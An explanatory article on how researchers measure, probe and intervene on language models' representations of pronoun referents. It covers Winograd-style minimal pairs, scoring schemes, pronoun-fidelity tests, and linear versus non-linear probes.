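# Finding and changing what a language model represents as the referent of a pronoun

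## Pronouns, referents and the inside of a language model

A pronoun is a word such as "he", "it" or "they" that stands in for a noun phrase. Readers have to work out from the surrounding text which person or thing it refers to. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict words from very large collections of text. They often interpret pronouns correctly, but it is less clear how. A network might form an internal record that a particular "he" is George, or it might use a simpler method, such as favoring the nearest name. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to distinguish these possibilities by examining the numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence, and by changing those numbers to see what happens.

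### One word changes who "he" is

Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, worked with pairs of sentences like this one:

- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful.
- Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available.

"He" refers to Paul when the adjective is "successful" and to George when it is "available", though the sentences are otherwise identical. In *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list the usual clues to a pronoun's referent, but the simplest ones don't help here. Agreement in number and gender allows both names. A preference for recently mentioned people favours George in both sentences, and a preference for grammatical subjects favours Paul in both, so a reader who relied on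 either would misread one of the sentences.

Readers use what they know about phone calls to work out who "he" is. Paul, who tries to call, may succeed or fail, and George, at the other end, may be free or busy. As Yamakoshi and colleagues point out, Paul's availability and George's success are not at issue. The word that changes the referent, "successful" or "available", is the context cue. Two sentences that differ only in the cue, with "he" referring to a different person in each, form a minimal pair. The cue identifies the referent only in combination with "tried to call" earlier in the sentence. An earlier verb can even favor one referent by itself. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "He lost the laptop" is usually about John after "John telephoned Bill" and about Bill after "John criticized Bill".

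The computer scientist Terry Winograd drew attention to such pairs in his dissertation, and researchers have since used collections of them to test machines. In the best-known pair, a city council denied demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

### Antecedents and referents

The candidates are the earlier noun phrases that could grammatically be the pronoun's antecedent, here "Paul" and "George". The antecedent is the candidate that actually determines what the pronoun refers to, which is "George" in the "available" sentence. The referent is the man George, not the word. Two expressions corefer when they have the same referent, and this relation is called coreference.

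The distinction between a word and the person it refers to matters more in longer texts, which often mention the same person several times. Jurafsky and Martin use a short news item about an executive, Victoria Chen, that later refers to her as "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". The "she" has three possible antecedents and one referent. A language model could link "she" to the closest of those antecedents without representing Chen herself. A test sentence that mentions each person only once before the pronoun cannot show whether a model does this or represents the person.

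"Reference" also has two meanings. Formal semanticists mean a relation between an expression and something in the real world. Computational linguists usually mean a relation between an expression and an entity in the discourse model, which is the reader's running representation of the people and things a text has introduced. Connecting that entity to a real individual is a further step called entity linking, which involves deciding, for instance, whether "Washington" is the state, the capital or the first president. Experiments on pronouns don't test that step. The sentence about Paul ringing George is invented, but "he" still has a right answer. A model could therefore resolve every pronoun correctly, and we still wouldn't know whether its words connect to anything outside the text.

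### What a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in small models and about a hundred in large ones. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds it to them. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe the running vector for one token as its residual stream. At the bottom of the stack, this vector holds little more than the token's identity and position, and it accumulates information about the context as it passes through the layers.

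An activation is the vector that the model holds for one token at one layer. BERT, an early and heavily studied model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 120 activations. The information that "he" refers to George could be in any one of them or spread across several, and much of the practical work in this field is finding it.

Within a layer, a feedforward network transforms each token's vector separately. Only the attention heads move information from one token to another. So if the word "available" influences what the model computes at "he", at least one attention head must have moved information about it there.

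A head does this with three vectors, which it computes from activations by multiplying them with learned matrices. The token that receives information supplies a query. Every token that might provide information supplies a key and a value. To decide how much "he" should take from "George", the head compares the query of the one with the key of the other:

score(he, George) = (query of "he" · key of "George") / √d

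The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a manageable range. The softmax function turns the scores for all the tokens into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, passes the sum through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of "he". The weights depend on the query and keys and show where the head gets information, but what it copies depends on the values. A head may put nearly all its weight on "George" and copy only the fact that the word is a name, so a picture of attention weights is weak evidence about coreference.

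After the last layer, the model converts a token's final vector into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Models differ in which word they predict, and the difference is large for pronouns.

The models behind chatbots predict the next word, and each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired, or too wide. At "it", the model has not yet seen the deciding word, and the activation may partly represent both the chicken and the road. The two sentences about Paul and George are identical up to and including "wasn't", so a next-word model computes identical activations for "he" in both, and no method of analysis could find the referent there. Researchers have to look at the cue or later, or change the task. When Yamakoshi and colleagues tested GPT-4, a next-word model,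 they showed it a whole sentence and then asked which of the two candidates the pronoun meant. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, made the pronoun itself the word to predict. A model may continue "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at" with "her" or "them", and its choice shows which people the pronoun refers to.

Masked models such as BERT learn by filling in blanks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, explain that BERT's training selects 15% of the tokens in a text, hides most of those, and has the network recover them from the words on both sides. So a cue after the pronoun can affect what the model computes at the pronoun's position. Yamakoshi and colleagues relied on this in their main experiments, where they replaced "he" with a blank and compared the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" in that slot.

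The arrangement is convenient but has two drawbacks. First, the model never processes a pronoun, only a gap that one of two names fits better. Second, masked models tend to be far smaller than the models people talk to, so a mechanism found in them may not exist in the larger models. Jurafsky and Martin give 550 million parameters (the numbers set during training) for a large multilingual masked model and 405 billion for Llama 3, which predicts the next word.

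### Reading the referent and showing that the model uses it

In studies of this kind, researchers try to answer two questions. Can someone who sees only the activations from one of the two sentences, and not the words, tell whether "he" is Paul or George? And if that person changes the activations to indicate the other man, does the model's prediction change to match? To answer the first question, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a property such as the referent. To answer the second, they need an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations while the model is running.

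Reading a model's activations without changing them can produce results that look very convincing. *Language Models as World Models*, a summer school talk (Andreas, 2024), described probes trained on texts about beakers of coloured liquid. Each text gives the beakers' starting contents, then instructions to pour, mix and empty them. A very simple probe recovered a beaker's final state from a language model's activations about 75% of the time. Assuming that nothing had ever changed would have scored 63%, so the margin was modest, but the activations evidently contained information about the beakers' state that no sentence had stated explicitly.

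Being able to read a pronoun's referent from a language model's activations does not show that the model uses that information. Suppose a house has a thermometer on the wall next to the thermostat that controls the boiler. The two show the same temperature all winter, so reading them can't reveal which one controls the heating. Warming each one separately by hand does reveal it, because the boiler shuts off only when the thermostat is warmed.

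The residual stream accumulates a good deal of information, some of which may have no effect on any prediction, so a probe might read "George" from an activation even if the model makes no use of that information. Andreas raised this worry about the beakers, that the probe might have found a correlation with no causal part in the model's output, and described a crude way to test it. The researchers took the activations for the first beaker from a text in which that beaker ended up empty, and the activations for the second beaker from a text in which the second ended up empty. They combined these activations, although neither text had described a world with both beakers empty. The model's continuations fitted that combined state much more often than they fitted either of the original ones, so the information about the beakers did affect the model's output.

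A model's answers do not always match what its activations encode. Andreas also compared probes with models' answers on question-answering data and found that they often disagreed, with the probes somewhat more accurate overall. The example in the talk was a model whose activations encode that the singer Sting is not a police officer, but which answers yes when asked whether he is.

An intervention also has to move the prediction in the right direction. Almost any large enough change to a network's activations will alter its output, so we learn nothing about pronouns from an edit that makes the model fill the blank with "the". An edit meant to turn George into Paul should raise the probability of "Paul", lower that of "George" and leave unrelated predictions roughly unchanged. Real edits often have less precise effects. When researchers edited a model's representation of Sundar Pichai, the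 head of Google, so that he worked for Apple, the model's text placed him at Apple but also changed his job to vice president.

### Situation models

Psychologists had a similar argument about human readers. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998), in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory*, recount that until the early 1980s many, perhaps most, cognitive psychologists thought understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983, one by Philip Johnson-Laird and one by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch, shifted attention to the representation of what the text describes, which van Dijk and Kintsch called a situation model. A situation model represents a particular event, such as Paul's call to George, rather than general knowledge of how phone calls go. In this account, a reader sets up a mental stand-in for each person and attaches later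 references to that person, including "he", to it.

In an early experiment, from 1972, John Bransford and colleagues had people listen to sentences and later asked which ones they had heard. Those who had heard that three turtles rested on a log while a fish swam beneath "them" often claimed to recognise a version in which the fish swam beneath "it". People rarely made that mistake when the turtles had rested beside the log. Changing "them" to "it" alters the wording equally in both cases, but it preserves the layout only when the turtles are on the log, because a fish beneath them is then also beneath the log. People had apparently remembered the scene but not the exact words.

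Zwaan and Radvansky also describe a study of translation from French, where "elle" can refer to a thing and must then be translated as "it". Fluent speakers wrote "it" in 90% of cases, while third-semester students wrote "he" or "she" in 63%. This shows that the fluent translators carried information from one sentence to the next. It is weaker evidence for a situation model than the turtle example, because a translator could get "elle" right by remembering the antecedent noun without picturing anything.

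Yamakoshi and colleagues tested language models on sentences like the one about Paul and George because such sentences rule out some of these easier routes. Both candidates are men, the grammar favours neither, and the text doesn't state the knowledge about calls needed to choose between them. If a model's prediction flips sharply with the cue, and the researchers have controlled for other explanations, they are willing to say that the model behaves as if it had a situation model. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that it builds the same kind of situation model as a human reader. They also concede that resolving a pronoun may not require much of a situation model. It might be enough to represent who was trying to call and who was being called, which is far less than a world model, an internal representation of the state of the world behind the input.

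## Choosing test sentences and measuring how the model resolves the pronoun

A study of how a model represents referents starts by measuring the model's behaviour. Researchers need test sentences that the model can't reliably get right without working out who the pronoun refers to, and a score that distinguishes this from guessing.

### Finding the person and choosing the pronoun

Pronoun tests use one of two tasks, which studies often merge. In coreference resolution, the text contains the pronoun and the model has to identify the person, such as whether "he" is Paul or George. In the reverse task, the person is known and the model has to supply the pronoun. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) call this pronoun fidelity in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. One of their texts begins "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." A later sentence mentions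 the accountant again, and the model should fill the blank before "charges for preparing tax returns" with "her".

A model that picks George over Paul has distinguished two people. Writing "her" for the accountant shows that the model has recovered something the text said about the accountant, but the pronoun singles her out only if nobody else in the text could be called "her".

With two men, the pronoun tells us nothing at all about which one the model means. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, make this point about texts such as "John infuriated Bill. He ...". Leaving out third parties, the probability of "he" as the next word is a sum:

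P(he) = P(John comes next) × P(he | John) + P(Bill comes next) × P(he | Bill)

The model outputs only the total, so we can't tell how much of it comes from John. If Mary replaces Bill, the second term is almost zero, and comparing "he" with "she" shows whom the model is about to mention. The masked models in *John praised Mary because he?* (2021) filled the blank in "John praised Mary because ___ was a dax", where "dax" is a made-up word that favours neither person. Because this test infers the choice of person from the choice of pronoun, it also picks up any general preference for one pronoun. Gautam and colleagues found that models tend to favour "he" when the context doesn't determine the pronoun. Varying the names and the order of the genders, as the 2021 experiment did with 200 versions of each sentence, partly offsets this preference.

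People also behave differently in the two tasks. In the human data that Lam and colleagues used, people took a given "he" to be the subject more often than they chose the subject as the next person to write about. The gap was 16.8 percentage points when the verb suggested the subject as the cause and 35.2 when it suggested the object. Writers tend to use pronouns for subjects, so the word "he" is itself evidence that it refers to John. Lam and colleagues tested four language models with several wordings of the question, and the gap appeared only with some wordings. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters came close to the human figures when asked a yes-or-no question (20.8 and 31 points). Whom a model mentions next is therefore poor evidence of how it interprets a pronoun.

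### Cues that give the answer away

A model can pass either task without tracking referents if the sentence contains an easier clue, such as gender, number or position. *Large Language Models Are Partially Primed in Pronoun Interpretation* (2023) notes that people tend to read an ambiguous pronoun as referring to the subject when there are no other clues. Most of the English and Chinese models in *Uncovering Constraint-Based Behavior in Neural Models via Targeted Fine-Tuning* (2021) instead tended to choose the object, which is the more recent name.

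As with Paul and George, these clues are the same in both sentences of a minimal pair, so a model that relies on them gives the same answer twice and gets only one sentence right.

Word association is harder to control, because only the cue changes between the two sentences in a pair. Yamakoshi and colleagues give the example of a blank followed by "was tasty", where "pie" is more likely than "boat" regardless of the rest of the sentence. If the other sentence in the pair ended in "was leaky", a model could get both right from the last word alone.

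Designers therefore have to filter their items. The Winograd Schema Challenge of 2012 required that its 273 items not be solvable using statistics from large collections of text. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) recounts how later researchers found items that broke this rule. Models' scores also fell when researchers swapped the positions of the two candidates, or chose candidates with a stronger association to the wrong answer. In addition, RedPajama, a large collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the items. The later WinoGrande set has about 44,000 crowd-written problems, and its creators used an algorithm to remove those that a machine could solve from surface patterns.

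### Two hundred pairs in four versions

Yamakoshi and colleagues drew their test sentences from both collections, starting with 70 from the Winograd set and 9,248 from the filtered part of WinoGrande. The filter had often removed one half of a pair, which left them with 1,361 intact pairs. They kept those in which both candidates come first, then the pronoun, then the cue, and in which the verb after the pronoun shows whether it is singular or plural. After some editing by hand, 200 pairs remained, 38 of them from the Winograd set.

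Each pair exists in four versions. Here is one of them, slightly shortened:

| Version | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Context cue | Joe paid the detective because ___ has received the report | Joe paid the detective because ___ has delivered the report |
| Context and syntax | Joe paid the detectives because ___ has received the report | Joe paid the detectives because ___ have delivered the report |
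| Syntax only | Joe paid the detectives because ___ has [hidden] the report | Joe paid the detectives because ___ have [hidden] the report |
| Synonyms | Joe paid the detective because ___ has received the report | Joe paid the detective because ___ has obtained the report |

In the first version, only knowledge about detectives and clients determines the referent. The second adds a grammatical clue, because "has" fits Joe and "have" fits the detectives. The third hides the informative word, so only the grammar determines the referent. Comparing the first with the third helps separate what the model does specifically to work out the situation from what it does to fill any blank with a suitable noun.

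Each of the 400 original sentences has a synonym version that changes a word but not the referent. If a model responded to "obtained" much as it responds to "delivered", researchers would suspect that it was reacting to the change of word, not of referent.

Yamakoshi and colleagues also tested whether word association alone could resolve the pronoun. They took the vector for each cue word before the first layer, where it contains no information about the rest of the sentence, and picked the candidate whose vector was more similar. This got both sentences right in about 16% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the simplest associations are not enough to resolve the pronouns in this set. The test would miss associations that involve several words, such as one between "delivered the report" and detectives in general. A model could compute such an association in later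 layers without using the fact that Joe paid anyone.

### Strict and weak scores

Let A be the sentence in which Paul "wasn't successful" and B the one in which George "wasn't available". The model sees each sentence with a blank in place of "he" and gives a probability to each name. Under the strict score, a pair counts only if the right name wins in both sentences:

P(Paul | A) > P(George | A) and P(George | B) > P(Paul | B)

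The weak score asks only whether the cue moves the preference in the right direction:

P(Paul | A) / P(George | A) > P(Paul | B) / P(George | B)

Suppose a model gives Paul a probability of 0.30 and George 0.10 in sentence A, and Paul 0.24 and George 0.16 in sentence B. The ratio of Paul's probability to George's falls from 3 in A to 1.5 in B, so the pair passes the weak test. It fails the strict test because Paul is still more probable than George in B. If the model instead gave Paul 0.12 and George 0.24 in B, the ratio there would be 0.5 and the pair would pass both tests. Any pair that passes the strict test also passes the weak one, because its ratio is above 1 in A and below 1 in B.

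A model that ignores the cue scores zero on the strict test, because it names the same man twice. On the weak test, a model whose preferences shift at random scores 50%. These are the results that Yamakoshi and colleagues reported in 2023:

| | Context cue, strict | Context cue, weak | Syntax only, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 11.0% | 59.5% | 81.5% |
| RoBERTa, large | 12.5% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
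| ALBERT, largest | 31.5% | 81.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 | 51.0% | – | – |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 67.3% | – | – |
| People | 94.1% | – | – |

BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, all masked models, did far better when grammar settled the question. With only the context cue, BERT scored well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it usually chose the same name whatever the cue. ALBERT's two scores are 50 points apart, so in half of all the pairs the cue shifted its preference in the right direction but not enough to change which name it chose. These pairs show that information about the cue reached the blank, even though the model didn't resolve both pronouns correctly.

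GPT-4 answered questions instead of filling blanks, and the researchers couldn't see its probabilities, so they couldn't compute a weak score. The 199 human participants answered the same sort of question, and nobody saw both halves of a pair. Individual human answers were right 87% of the time. A pair score computed from those same answers couldn't be higher than 87%, so the human pair score of 94.1% presumably uses the majority answer for each sentence. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning got 82% of single sentences right, so it trails people by 5 points on single sentences and 27 on pairs.

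### Newer models and ordinary text

Results for later models mostly come from related tests that score one sentence at a time. Gevers and colleagues list WinoGrande scores of 80.2% for the largest Llama 2, 83.7% for the largest Gemma 2 and 87.5% for GPT-4, against 94% for people. When they rewrote the sentences so that the blank came at the end, every model they tested did worse. The largest Llama 2 dropped from 78% to 70% in their own runs. Part of the drop may come from a change in scoring, because they compared the probabilities of the words after the blank in the original format and the probabilities of the candidates in the rewritten one.

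Good results on these constructed sentences don't guarantee good results on ordinary ones. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with Maverick, a smaller system trained specifically for coreference. Llama scored higher on the original Winograd items (82% to 71%), but Maverick scored higher on pronouns from a collection of English exams (94% to 88%) and from a mixed-genre collection (90% to 84%).

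Ordinary pronouns often depend on gender and number, which Winograd items exclude by design, but neglect of these features probably explains few of Llama's errors. When Porada and Cheung stated each candidate's gender in the prompt, accuracy on another collection rose only from 86% to 87%, and stating the number didn't help. They suggest instead that Winograd items suit language models because the right referent is also the noun that fits best in the pronoun's place, and finding words that fit is very close to what the models learn in training. In ordinary text the right referent may not be the noun that fits best, which is another reason for caution about experiments that replace "he" with a blank.

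Using a wider set of tests, Porada (2025) similarly finds in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that language models do well on standard tests but often fail when the context changes slightly.

### Keeping track of someone's pronoun

The accountant example comes from RUFF, a collection of more than five million short texts by Gautam and colleagues. The first sentence of each text introduces someone by occupation and gives their pronoun, which is "he", "she", "they" or the newer "xe". The last sentence mentions the same person and leaves a blank for the pronoun. Up to five sentences in between may describe somebody else with a different pronoun, such as a taxpayer who needed coffee because "their" day had started early. The occupation doesn't determine the pronoun, so a model has to take it from the text and match it to the right person. Researchers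 call the link between an entity and its attributes binding.

Most models did fairly well when the text mentioned only one person, but a model can succeed in that case by repeating the only pronoun so far. Adding one sentence about somebody else lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. People filled in the blanks with 99.8% accuracy, no matter how many distracting sentences there were.

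The kind of model mattered more than its size. With five distracting sentences, the largest Llama 2, a next-word model, scored 37%, where picking one of the four pronouns at random would score 25%. MosaicBERT, a masked model about 500 times smaller, scored 87%. Gautam and colleagues compared each wrong answer with the distracting pronoun and with the pronoun the model chose when given only the last sentence. Next-word models mostly repeated the distracting pronoun, and did so more often as distractors were added. Masked models increasingly gave the pronoun they had chosen for the last sentence alone.

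Errors are easier to interpret than successes. If a model writes the taxpayer's "their" for the accountant, it has failed to use the link between person and pronoun, whether or not its activations contain that link. But a model that correctly writes "her" may have either used the link or copied the first pronoun in the text, which is always the right one in RUFF. Gautam and colleagues point out this flaw, which could partly explain MosaicBERT's good score. Texts that sometimes introduce the distracting person first would distinguish these two explanations.

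In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) made a German version. German nouns for occupations usually show gender, so "die Tierärztin", a female vet, calls for "sie" even if no earlier sentence has used the pronoun. The seven models they tested chose "er" and "sie" almost perfectly from the noun alone, but almost never produced the two gender-neutral pronouns in the test, "xier" and "en", unless the text had introduced them. Accuracy still fell sharply when the text included sentences about another person, and most of the errors again repeated that person's pronoun, even though the noun right before the blank was often enough to rule it out. A model may therefore fail to use a clue that it uses well in isolation when there is a competing word nearby.

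Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, compared six models with versions that DeepSeek had trained further on the written reasoning of its R1 model, mostly about mathematics, code and logic. These versions write out their reasoning before answering. Across three tests of each task, their accuracy was 31% higher in relative terms. Accuracy was still about 20 percentage points lower for choosing the pronoun than for finding the person, because the model must work out whom the blank refers to and then also produce that person's pronoun in the right form, such as "her" rather than "hers".

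It isn't clear how much of the gain is due to reasoning. Five of the six original models had no training in following instructions, and the further training taught them this as well as reasoning. The sixth, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained less on finding the person and got worse on two of the three pronoun-choice tests. For the Qwen models, Gautam also looked at versions with ordinary instruction training, and these gained more on choosing the pronoun than the reasoning versions did.

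Most of the retrained models scored only slightly above chance on the tests where Gautam could calculate chance. They have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters and are far from the strongest models of 2026, so their scores don't show the limit of what language models can do. In *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), another test of how models handle different pronouns, GPT-4o scored 96.3% with "he", 95.2% with "she" and 98.2% with "they".

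### Why interventions use the items a model gets right

After scoring a model, researchers usually intervene only on the items it got right. If ALBERT answers "Paul" to both sentences about the phone call, there is no correct choice of George to explain. Exchanging activations between the two sentences may then change very little, and we couldn't tell whether the researchers had picked the wrong activations or the model had never used the cue. When a pair passes the strict test, the model's answer changes from one sentence to the other, and researchers can check whether exchanging activations reproduces that change.

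The strict test leaves a smaller and less typical sample. ALBERT passed it on 63 of the 200 context-cue pairs. For their main analysis, Yamakoshi and colleagues also required success on the syntax-only version, which left 58 pairs, judging by their statistical tests. BERT passed on only 22.

The remaining pairs are likely to be ones where the cue has an unusually strong effect or where the model had little initial preference between the two names. Some may be easy for the wrong reason, although the word-vector check solved only 9 or 10 of the 63, and the model may get others right by luck. A mechanism found in these pairs explains how ALBERT resolves the pronouns it gets right, but may be missing from the other two thirds of the pairs. Comparing models also becomes harder because each is tested on a different selection of sentences. A difference between BERT and ALBERT could be due to using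 22 pairs for one and 63 for the other.

Researchers can check for this by repeating the intervention on the items they left out. Yamakoshi and colleagues did so and found similar effects in pairs that passed only the weak test. This makes it less likely that their result depends on which pairs they selected, at least among pairs where the cue moved the model's preference in the right direction.

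## Training a probe to read the referent and ruling out shortcuts

Once researchers have sentence pairs that a model gets right, they can look for the referent in its activations. They run the sentences through the model, save one or more activations from each, label them with the correct referent, and train a probe to predict the label. Then they test the probe on activations from other sentences. They keep the language model's parameters fixed because, as *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) points out, training could otherwise rearrange the model's activations to suit the probe.

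A high test score shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the referent, but the probe could make that prediction in several ways. It may have read the model's own representation of who "he" is. It may have read a simpler feature that usually goes with the right referent, such as which name is the subject. Or it may have computed the referent itself from the words of the sentence, which the activations also encode. Much of the effort in a probing study goes into distinguishing these possibilities.

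### Which token to read

The pronoun's activations are the obvious place to look for the referent. *Picking BERT's Brain* (2020) gives some evidence that BERT keeps information about the antecedent there. The paper used sentences in which grammar alone determines the antecedent. It built three sets of artificial vectors by joining each pronoun's vector to one for its antecedent, for the other noun in the sentence, or for an unrelated noun. The pattern of similarities among BERT's own pronoun activations best matched the pattern in the set built with the antecedents.

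In a next-word model, probing at the pronoun is useful only if the deciding information comes before it. This rules out the Paul and George example, where the cue comes last. *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (Davis and van Schijndel, 2020) includes a suitable example. In "Sally frightened Mary because she was so terrifying", most people take "she" to be Sally, but if "feared" replaces "frightened", they take "she" to be Mary. The verb comes before "she", so a next-word model could represent a preference for one of the women at the pronoun.

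The activations at the candidate names are less informative. A next-word model computes its activation for "George" before it reaches "he", so that activation can't show whether "he" will refer to George. It is still useful to compare with the pronoun's activation.

Researchers can also read a later word, such as the cue or the full stop, by which time a next-word model has processed the whole sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, read full stops because, in their preliminary tests, these encoded characters' traits more reliably than random tokens did. But a full stop's activation also contains a lot of other information. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), probes identified a sentence's subject, verb and object from its full stop with high accuracy. If "he" refers to the subject in most training sentences, a probe can score well by reading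 the subject. Minimal pairs guard against this because the subject is the same in both sentences.

### Which layer to read

The last layer is a common choice but often a poor one, since its activations mainly serve to predict a word. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compared it with a layer 60% of the way up in three Llama 3 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, using the earlier layer raised accuracy from 60.8% to 67.3% in classifying the sentiment of financial news and from 91.3% to 93.3% in classifying the topics of encyclopedia entries, but it made no difference on some other tasks. These tasks classify whole texts, so the results only suggest where to start looking for a referent. Bogdan and Lindsey chose layer 45 of 64.

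A probe can also learn how much weight to give each layer. The coreference probe in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* read a weighted mix of all BERT's layers. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), probes for tasks about meaning put more weight on the upper layers than probes for grammar did.

Most researchers train a probe on every layer. If they then report the best score from 64 layers, that score is partly due to luck. To avoid this, they can choose the layer using one set of sentences and measure the probe's accuracy on another.

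### What the probe should predict

With two candidates, the simplest label is "first" or "second". The probe then needs only one activation, and guessing is right 50% of the time if the labels are balanced. This label works if the model represents the referent similarly whatever the names are, for example as "the one who made the call".

The alternative is to give the probe two activations, one for the pronoun and one for an earlier mention, and train it to predict whether they corefer. This suits ordinary text, where the number of candidates varies. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) used this format for a range of tasks, including a set of Winograd-style sentences on which the results were noisy enough that the researchers averaged five runs. But a probe with both activations can predict coreference correctly even if the model never connected the two mentions, because it can decode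 "masculine singular" from both "he" and "George" and rely on the match.

Researchers also have to decide whether labels should record the human reading, as they normally do, or the model's own answer. If they record the model's answer, the probe shows what leads to that answer, even when it is wrong. Some sentences also have no clear answer. *Correct-Detect* (2025) let people and models indicate how sure they were that "she" meant Chloe or Emma. In sentences that people found clear, Llama 3.1 labeled the pronoun ambiguous much more often than people did, and it didn't adjust when the sentences were ambiguous. On such items, a probe's output might differ from the human label because the model has no settled referent.

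*Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) formalizes the aim of probing as testing whether a model has learned to represent the latent variables behind its training text, the unwritten facts that explain why the words are as they are. The referent of "he" is one such variable, because the writer knows who "he" is and chooses the next words accordingly without stating it.

### Linear and non-linear probes

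A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results to get one score per answer, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Ah + b)

A simple non-linear probe, called a multi-layer perceptron, inserts an intermediate step, in which the function g sets negative numbers to zero:

p = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

The verbs "frightened" and "feared" show why this matters. Suppose the sentence can end in "so terrifying" or "so timid". "She" is then:

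| | she was so terrifying | she was so timid |
|---|---|---|
| Sally frightened Mary because | Sally | Mary |
| Sally feared Mary because | Mary | Sally |

Neither the verb nor the adjective determines the referent alone. Suppose that the full stop's activation records the two words separately, without the model having combined them. Let v be +1 for "frightened" and −1 for "feared", and let a be +1 for "terrifying" and −1 for "timid". A linear probe computes w₁v + w₂a + c and answers "Sally" if the result is positive. Both v and a have opposite signs in the two Sally sentences, so the scores of those sentences add up to 2c. The same is true of the two Mary sentences. To get all four right, the probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be zero or negative, which is impossible because they are equal. A non-linear probe can get all four right by combining the words itself.

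The main argument for linear probes is that if one reads the referent correctly in all four kinds of sentence, something before the probe must have combined the verb and the adjective. A linear probe also identifies a direction in activation space, which researchers can later try to erase or shift.

However, a model may store useful information in a form that no linear probe can read. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared linear and non-linear probes on ELMo, a language model from before BERT. The two did about equally well at identifying parts of speech (97.2% for the linear probe and 97.3% for the non-linear one). For finding which word another word depends on grammatically, the non-linear probe scored 92.3% and the simpler probe 89.0%. Coreference is also a relation between words, so a linear probe's failure is weak evidence that the model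 doesn't represent the referent.

### An early study of pronouns in ordinary text

*Probing for Referential Information in Language Models* (Sorodoc, Gulordava and Boleda, 2020) applied most of these steps to a pronoun probe. It tested two models that are now outdated. One was TransformerXL, a next-word transformer with 151 million parameters. The largest Llama 3 has more than 2,000 times as many. The other was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far.

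The texts came from OntoNotes, a collection of news, magazine and web writing in which annotators marked the expressions that corefer. For each pronoun, the probe received the activations of the preceding 60 tokens and had to pick one from an earlier mention of the same entity. In one passage, "she" follows "Yeping Wang was born in Shanghai in 1926" and another "She", so "Yeping", "Wang" and "She" were all correct. The researchers trained the probe on 4,949 pronouns and tested it on 45,665. Training sets are usually larger than test sets, but they chose a small one partly because it gives a probe less chance to learn the task by itself.

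The probe takes the last-layer activation hᵢ of each token in the window, and that of the pronoun, hₜ, and transforms them all in the same way:

oᵢ = ReLU(Whᵢ + b)

W is a learned matrix that turns the transformer's 1,024 numbers into 650, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The probe then compares each token with the pronoun and converts the scores into probabilities over the window:

sᵢ = oᵢ · oₜ

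pᵢ = softmax(sᵢ)

The target p\* divides the probability equally among the right tokens, so "Yeping", "Wang" and "She" get a third each and everything else gets zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the difference between the two distributions:

L = Σ p\*ᵢ log(p\*ᵢ / pᵢ)

If the probe gives each of those three tokens a probability of 0.2, the loss is log(0.333/0.2), or about 0.51. The loss reaches zero when each token gets a probability of one third.

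Sorodoc and colleagues compared the probe with two rules, and with the token whose activation was most similar to the pronoun's before any training:

| Method | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 64.8% | 75.9% |
| Most similar activation | 41.7% | 48.5% |
| Nearest token with the same form, such as "she" for "she" | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Nearest annotated mention | 56.1% | 56.1% |

The LSTM's probe barely beat the same-form rule, while the transformer's beat it by 14.6 percentage points. Training the probe added 23 to 28 points over raw similarity, and the researchers took this gain from so few examples as a sign that the information was easy to extract. The probe's size weakens this argument. For the transformer, W contains about 666,000 adjustable numbers, more than 130 for every training item, so the probe could have learned things that the transformer itself didn't represent.

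The probe used grammatical number. When it chose a noun as the antecedent of a singular pronoun, the noun was singular 98.7% of the time. For plural pronouns, the noun was plural 72.5% of the time, and some of the exceptions were correct, since "they" can refer to a singular noun such as "the audience".

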